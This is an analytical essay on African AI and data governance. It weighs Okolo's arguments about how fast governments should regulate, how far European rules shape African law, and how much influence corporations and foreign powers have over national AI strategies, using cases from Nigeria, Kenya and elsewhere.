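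Musoni, who worked with Okolo on the 2026 mapping study, made a firmer case for data laws in 2023. In ECDPM's *Looking into the crystal ball*, Musoni argued that African governments should prioritise stronger data governance over AI-specific laws. Musoni thought that passing AI laws early could stifle innovation, and that governments would learn what rules they need from supervised trials of new products. Musoni also wanted independent regulators and fines large enough to matter to foreign companies.

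In 2023 the cryptocurrency project Worldcoin offered Kenyans tokens worth about $49 to have their eyes scanned, and the authorities suspended it. A later study by Mutung'u and two colleagues, which Yilma and Wodajo summarise, found several breaches of Kenya's data protection law and problems with enforcement, including over the deletion of data. Kenya could act against a foreign technology company without an AI law, but only after people had handed over their scans.

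Data protection laws are a limited check on AI in warfare and policing, two of the uses Okolo most wants to restrict. They cover personal data, so they barely address AI weapons, and some give the state special treatment, as Mauritius's does when ministries share information. Better data laws would also do little about the concentration of power, a topic Iluobe and Selvan found largely missing from the strategies.

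### How quickly should governments act?

Sidney (2026), an attorney, argues in *Africa Is Writing AI Rules Faster Than the World Notices* that African governments are not behind and already regulate AI through data protection law, limits on automated decisions and rules for public purchasing. Sidney sees the danger as "governance without power", meaning good rules that large foreign companies can ignore.

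Sidney and Okolo agree that data protection law already regulates AI to some extent. To fill the gaps, Okolo mostly wants better laws and stronger regulators, while Sidney wants governments to use their bargaining power, for example by setting shared conditions for any company that sells AI to the state. Okolo's RICE framework does not include this approach, though it could be effective if she is right that governments are the largest market for AI in Africa.

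Sidney's claim that Africa is "often ahead" is less convincing. The article describes laws and strategies but gives little evidence that they have changed how companies behave. Okolo's examples of fines and warnings are better evidence, and they show a system that has only started to work.

In the interview, Okolo said that governments should reform data laws now, as protection while they take more time over AI laws. This explains two of her statements that seem to conflict. In March 2024 she wrote that the need for AI governance had reached an "unprecedented level of urgency". Four months later she said that being slow to regulate AI was "not necessarily a bad thing" and that African countries should not rush.

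Okolo does not explain how long governments should wait. When the interviewer asked her what speed was appropriate, she said it depended on the government. She favored caution because AI can harm people and communities, but that is also a reason to act sooner.

Iluobe and Selvan argue that countries shouldn't wait until they have met basic needs to work on AI safety, because some of the harm has already happened. During Kenya's 2022 elections, for example, altered audio clips and social media bots helped inflame ethnic tensions.

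Okolo could resolve much of the tension by naming the uses of AI that need regulation before a general law is passed. Policing is an obvious candidate. A short law restricting police use of facial recognition would need far less time and expertise than a full AI act, and it would cover an area that data protection law may not.

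## Does she think African states are copying foreign rules, and who shapes their policies?

Okolo does not claim that African governments simply copy foreign rules. She thinks European rules put pressure on them, and that technology companies, donors and rival powers have too much say in their AI policies. There is good evidence that these outsiders take part in making policy, but much less evidence that they have changed the policies' content.

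### What she says about European rules

In 2024, Okolo mostly treated the European Union as a useful example. In her March commentary for Brookings, she wrote that the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) had laid "a strong foundation" for the EU's AI Act. In her July interview with Brookings, she said GDPR did "a very good job" on enforcement and that she wanted more governments to have that capacity.

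The March commentary calls for "culturally aligned and feasible governance solutions" because African countries face different problems from Western ones. Okolo did not recommend adopting the European text.

Her language was stronger by 2026. In *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, Okolo and Raji (2026) write that European dominance "compels" countries in Africa, Asia and Latin America "to conform to frameworks that often overlook their unique challenges". They link this to the Brussels Effect, the spread of EU rules to other countries through market access, legal reach or imitation.

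Their African examples show little compulsion. They describe the African Union's Continental AI Strategy as African-centred and contrast it with the EU's approach, which sorts AI systems by how much risk they pose. The African strategy groups risks by type: harm to the environment, problems within AI systems such as bias, wider effects such as unemployment, and threats to African values.

That contrast is also less sharp than they suggest. Akana and King'ori report that the continental strategy, which Okolo helped draft, encourages risk-based regulation and suggests that governments consider the EU's AI Act as an example of best practice.

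Okolo and Raji also count the lack of European-style risk levels in a Nigerian AI bill as a weakness, so they are partly judging the bill by the EU's law. Okolo seems to support selective borrowing from foreign rules, but she worries that governments have too little freedom to choose what they borrow.

### How do EU rules reach Africa?

In their November 2026 mapping study, Okolo and colleagues examine several outside influences on African AI and data policy: the Brussels Effect, the legal reach of the AI Act and GDPR, competition between the United States and China, and the international AI safety summits. European rules can reach African countries in three ways:

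- **Market access:** a company that sells in many countries may follow the strictest rules everywhere. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), it then lobbies other governments to adopt similar rules, and the money it has spent on compliance becomes a barrier to competitors.
- **Legal reach:** like GDPR, the AI Act applies to some organisations outside the EU, as *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (2026) notes. A Kenyan company that sells recruitment software to French employers, for example, would come under the Act whatever Kenyan law required.
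- **Imitation:** a government writes European-style rules into its own law.

Only imitation involves an African state copying foreign rules, and the evidence for it is strongest in data protection. Ferracane, González and van der Marel (2024) found in *The Brussels effect in Africa* that GDPR had influenced personal data rules in most African countries. Pollicy (2025), a Ugandan civic technology group, calls the EU "the primary standard setter of digital regulation".

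Not all African rules follow the European model. The published version of *The Brussels effect in Africa* sorts African rules on data transfers into three models: an open one promoted by the United States, a conditional one promoted by the EU, and a state-controlled one promoted by China.

The EU has also helped pay for African rule-making. In her 2024 paper on data governance, Okolo describes HIPSSA, a project launched in 2008 with support from the European Commission and the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency. The project supported many regional efforts to develop digital policies in sub-Saharan Africa. She mentions it as background, without criticising it.

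### The case against the European model

Kenya's and Ethiopia's draft AI laws are the clearest examples of imitation in AI policy. In a June 2026 article for The Conversation Africa, Yilma and Mutung'u report that both drafts adopt the EU's risk-based approach. The EU bans AI systems that pose unacceptable risks, such as those used for social scoring, and sets requirements for less dangerous ones, with heavy duties on systems that could affect people's health, safety or basic rights.

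One of Yilma and Mutung'u's two objections is that a new AI law could go unenforced, because African governments often fail to enforce the technology laws they already have. Many have passed data protection laws without setting up a regulator, or have set one up without enough money to do its job.

They also object that the European approach assumes conditions that many African countries lack, including mature digital markets, well-funded regulators and consumers who know their rights. They do not think the approach is bad in itself. They want governments to start by asking how companies and public bodies use AI in Africa, who controls the data and who suffers when a system fails. They note, for instance, that automated content moderation works poorly in African languages, a problem that a law written for Europe could easily miss.

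The enforcement objection applies to any new AI law, including one written entirely in Africa. Yilma and Mutung'u suggest that poor fit "perhaps" explains why data protection laws work badly, but a lack of money and staff could explain it just as well. Borrowed rules can work where a regulator is active. Kenya's data protection law, for example, closely resembles GDPR, and its regulator has fined several companies.

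Kenya and Ethiopia may still struggle to enforce a law as demanding as the AI Act. The Stimson Center's *Priorities for Africa* uses both countries as its case studies of the harm weak institutions cause.

Some critics of the European model want much lighter rules. The Center for Data Innovation (2026), a think tank, argues that copying EU law would slow technology adoption, burden domestic firms and entrench Western competitors. It recommends "innovation-friendly" rules suited to local needs. Large technology companies would also gain from lighter rules, so rejecting the European model does not by itself protect a country from foreign influence.

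### The case for borrowing

Borrowing foreign rules saves a government some drafting work, which matters where few officials understand AI. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* predicts that the cost of adopting a regulatory model will matter more to developing economies than the quality of the rights it offers. That is plausible, but the full cost includes enforcement. A ministry can quickly copy a rule on testing high-risk systems, but it may need years to train people to check the tests.

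Compatible rules can also make trade easier. The EU and Kenya closed talks on data adequacy in November 2026, according to *EU and Kenya Agree AI Cooperation and Close Data Adequacy Talks* (Whitehead, 2026). An adequacy decision means the EU considers another country's data protection essentially equivalent to its own, so companies can send personal data there without extra legal safeguards. Such a decision would help Kenyan firms that handle data for European customers. The two sides also agreed to explore a shared AI computing facility for Kenyan startups and researchers.

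ECDPM's *How Africa and Europe could create global AI governance rules* argues that Africa may benefit from engaging with EU rules, but should set its own agenda and adapt only the parts that suit it. Okolo took a similar position in 2024.

Copying foreign rules makes most sense for data transfers, where the benefit depends on matching a trading partner's standards. It makes less sense for deciding which uses of AI to ban or restrict, because that depends on how people in the country use AI and what harm it does there.

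### Her argument about corporate capture

Okolo is more critical of companies than of European lawmakers. She makes her main argument in *Corporate Interests Must Not Co-Opt Africa's AI Moment*, a 2026 opinion piece in Pan African Review. It is about corporate capture, the bending of public rules to serve the companies they are meant to govern.

Okolo points to how quickly AI companies are expanding in Africa. OpenAI announced a partnership with the University of Lagos in October 2025, and three months later it joined the Gates Foundation in a $50 million project to bring AI into health care in Rwanda. She accepts that such projects may help, but says there is little evidence of long-term benefits for the people who take part. She also argues that free computing power and training do not cancel out the companies' lobbying against regulation.

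Her main African example is Nigeria, where she says Google, Meta and Microsoft supported the drafting of the national AI strategy. She adds that work on AI and data governance in Africa has support from the German development agency GIZ, the European Union, the philanthropic organisation Luminate and two UN bodies, the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) and UNESCO. She worries that outside funders could steer African research in ways that make it easier to extract data, rely on low-paid labour and flatten cultural differences in AI models.

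Including donors and UN bodies stretches the idea of capture. An AI strategy is not meant to regulate UNESCO, so it would not gain from weak rules the way a technology company would. Donors can still push a government toward the wrong priorities, but that is a different problem and may need a different remedy.

Okolo uses Brazil as an example of what could happen in Africa. She writes that lobbying by OpenAI, Meta, Amazon and Google in 2025 led the Brazilian government to remove content recommendation algorithms from the high-risk category in its AI Act. She expects the danger to be greater in Africa, where regulators have fewer resources. Her chapter with Raji describes the Brazilian text as a pending bill, so the companies appear to have changed a draft rather than a law in force. The comparison is still useful because she identifies a specific provision and how it changed, but she gives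 no equally precise example from an African country.

She proposes five remedies:

- **Independent regulators**, with dedicated public funding, open appointments and rules on conflicts of interest.
- **Disclosure** of companies' lobbying, their financial ties to officials and advisory bodies, and the full terms of public-private AI partnerships.
- **Support for local institutions**, including money for startups and government purchases of locally developed systems.
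- **Regional coordination**, so that countries do not compete for investment by weakening their rules.
- **Training and better pay** for officials, to stop skilled regulators from leaving for the private sector.

Disclosure is the best place to start because it costs far less than a new regulator or higher salaries, and it would provide the evidence needed to tell whether capture is happening. Okolo could make disclosure more useful by asking governments to publish the comments that companies submit on draft strategies and bills.

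In a February 2026 interview in *Reframing Impact*, Okolo (2026) also advised governments on individual deals. A company may offer an AI system cheaply for the first few years, then leave the government with costs it cannot afford as use grows. Contracts may also give outsiders access to sensitive data. She called a health partnership between Kenya and the United States "unreasonable" because it would give the United States access to Kenyan health data for decades.

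### Have outsiders changed the policies?

Nigeria provides the best evidence of corporate influence. Oxford Law Blogs (2026) reports that Meta, Google and Microsoft helped create the workshop at which the country's AI strategy was developed. The strategy also states that a Google report, *AI Sprinters*, "guided" it. That report recommends "100% adoption of cloud-first policies", which would benefit Google's cloud business.

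The reference to Google's report is stronger evidence than the companies' presence at a workshop, because in it the government itself says what influenced the document. It does not show which passages came from Google, or whether Nigeria would have favoured cloud services anyway. To find out, researchers would have to compare earlier drafts with later ones, or Google's recommendations with the final text.

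Tech Economy reports that Meta, Google and Microsoft also joined UNDP and UNESCO in providing $3.5 million in 2024 to start carrying out the strategy. This doesn't show that the funders influenced the text. But the strategy has no clear budget of its own, so funders could have considerable influence over which parts go ahead.

There is also evidence against capture. According to iAfrica, draft AI policies released by Nigeria, Egypt and Kenya since January 2025 describe dependence on US technology companies as a threat to security and sovereignty. South Africa's withdrawn draft did the same. Companies in full control of the drafting would probably have removed such passages. But a government can complain about dependence and still recommend policies that deepen it, so this evidence rules out only the strongest version of the claim.

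Okolo said in *Reframing Impact* that large technology companies were pushing governments to weaken data privacy rules, and named Meta as one that had helped draft strategies. She did not identify any rule that an African government had weakened as a result.

Meta's public position is milder. Digital Watch's *Open Forum #56 Shaping Africas Digital Future a Forum on Data Governance* (2025) records that Kojo Boakye, the company's head of public policy for Africa, called for more consistent data laws across the continent and warned against over-regulation. These public remarks are weak evidence of what Meta asks for in private.

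Donors have also tried to influence strategies directly. In Ecofin Agency's *Africa risks becoming a testing ground not a builder*, Emmanuel Elolo Agbenonwossi, who worked on Guinea's strategy, says donors initially wanted it to cover three years. He gives this as an example of how to push back. He thinks the source of the money matters less than whether a country defines its own aims and defends them in negotiations. His team held 78 consultations to establish what the country had and needed. Such work makes it easier for a government to refuse a donor's plan.

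### What does her role in Nigeria add?

Okolo helped draft Nigeria's strategy, so she had a better chance than most critics to see what the companies did. This makes her statement that they supported the drafting more credible, and Oxford Law Blogs separately corroborates it. She also works for a UN office, which gives her little reason to exaggerate the influence of UN bodies.

But she has not described anything the companies added to the strategy, removed from it or blocked. When she recommended Nigeria's drafting workshop as a model in July 2024, she did not mention the companies. She may have learned more since then or changed her mind.

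She also worked on the document, so she shares some responsibility for it. If it favours Google, outside pressure would be a convenient explanation for her. Her account is good evidence that companies took part, but other people's records would be better evidence of what difference the companies made.

### China, the West and the Gulf

In her April 2026 essay, Okolo extends the argument from companies to governments. She thinks competition between outside powers gives African countries access to money and technology but could leave them dependent.

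| Outside power | Main contribution | Examples in her essay | Her concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Data centres, networks and electricity | Huawei has pledged over $400 million for data centres and 5G labs; Chinese firms fund power projects in 15 countries, against three for the United States | Control over infrastructure could become political leverage |
| Western governments and donors | Research funding, training and policy advice | An £80 million programme announced at the 2023 AI safety summit in Britain | Governments may build their policies around funders' priorities |
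| United Arab Emirates | Investment in computing | $1 billion for AI across Africa, and a separate $1 billion deal with Ghana | The country has supported autocratic leaders and armed groups |

Africa Confidential's *Who governs Africa's algorithms?* (2026) similarly describes Gulf states, China and the United States as buying influence with data centres and other AI infrastructure. Okolo writes only that China's role "could translate" into leverage, and she does not name a case in which China used a data centre to change an African country's AI policy.

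The Western programme was tied more directly to policy, since one of its goals was to help at least ten countries draft AI laws. Okolo found few updates on its progress, so the programme is evidence of what the funders intended, but not of what they achieved.

She also writes that the AI safety summits and UN resolutions "heavily influence AI policy choices" in Africa. This is one of her weaker claims. African governments have signed several declarations, but none is binding. If the summits strongly influenced policy, national strategies should discuss the risks of advanced AI at length, but Iluobe and Selvan found that governments mostly discuss economic development and near-term harms.

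African governments also had a small presence at the 2026 summit in India. CIPESA's *India AI Impact Summit* counts two African heads of state, from Mauritius and Seychelles, and ministers from four other countries.

### Several partners and joint bargaining

Okolo advises African governments to work with several outside partners, so that no single country or company controls the systems they depend on. A government with two offers can also refuse the worse one. She also wants partners' systems to work together, since a country that buys incompatible equipment from several suppliers may end up locked in to all of them. Small or poor countries that receive only one offer will find this advice hardest to follow.

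She wants those countries to act together through African institutions on computing infrastructure, scientific training and common rules. At the Digital Watch forum, Sierra Leone's communications minister, Salima Bah, said that the imbalance of power with large technology companies sometimes drives smaller countries to "more draconian approaches". Bargaining together could give them a better option, because a company that can threaten to leave a small market over a rule it dislikes would find it much harder to leave most of a continent.

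However, Musoni, Karkare and Teevan (2024) found in *Cross-border data flows in Africa* that national data agendas diverged from the African Union's plans, and that Senegal, Nigeria and Mozambique each faced different difficulties.

Kenya is negotiating with the EU on its own, and may gain easier data transfers and access to computing power that its neighbours lack. Countries that can make such deals have less reason to wait for a common African position, even though their support would often give it the most weight.
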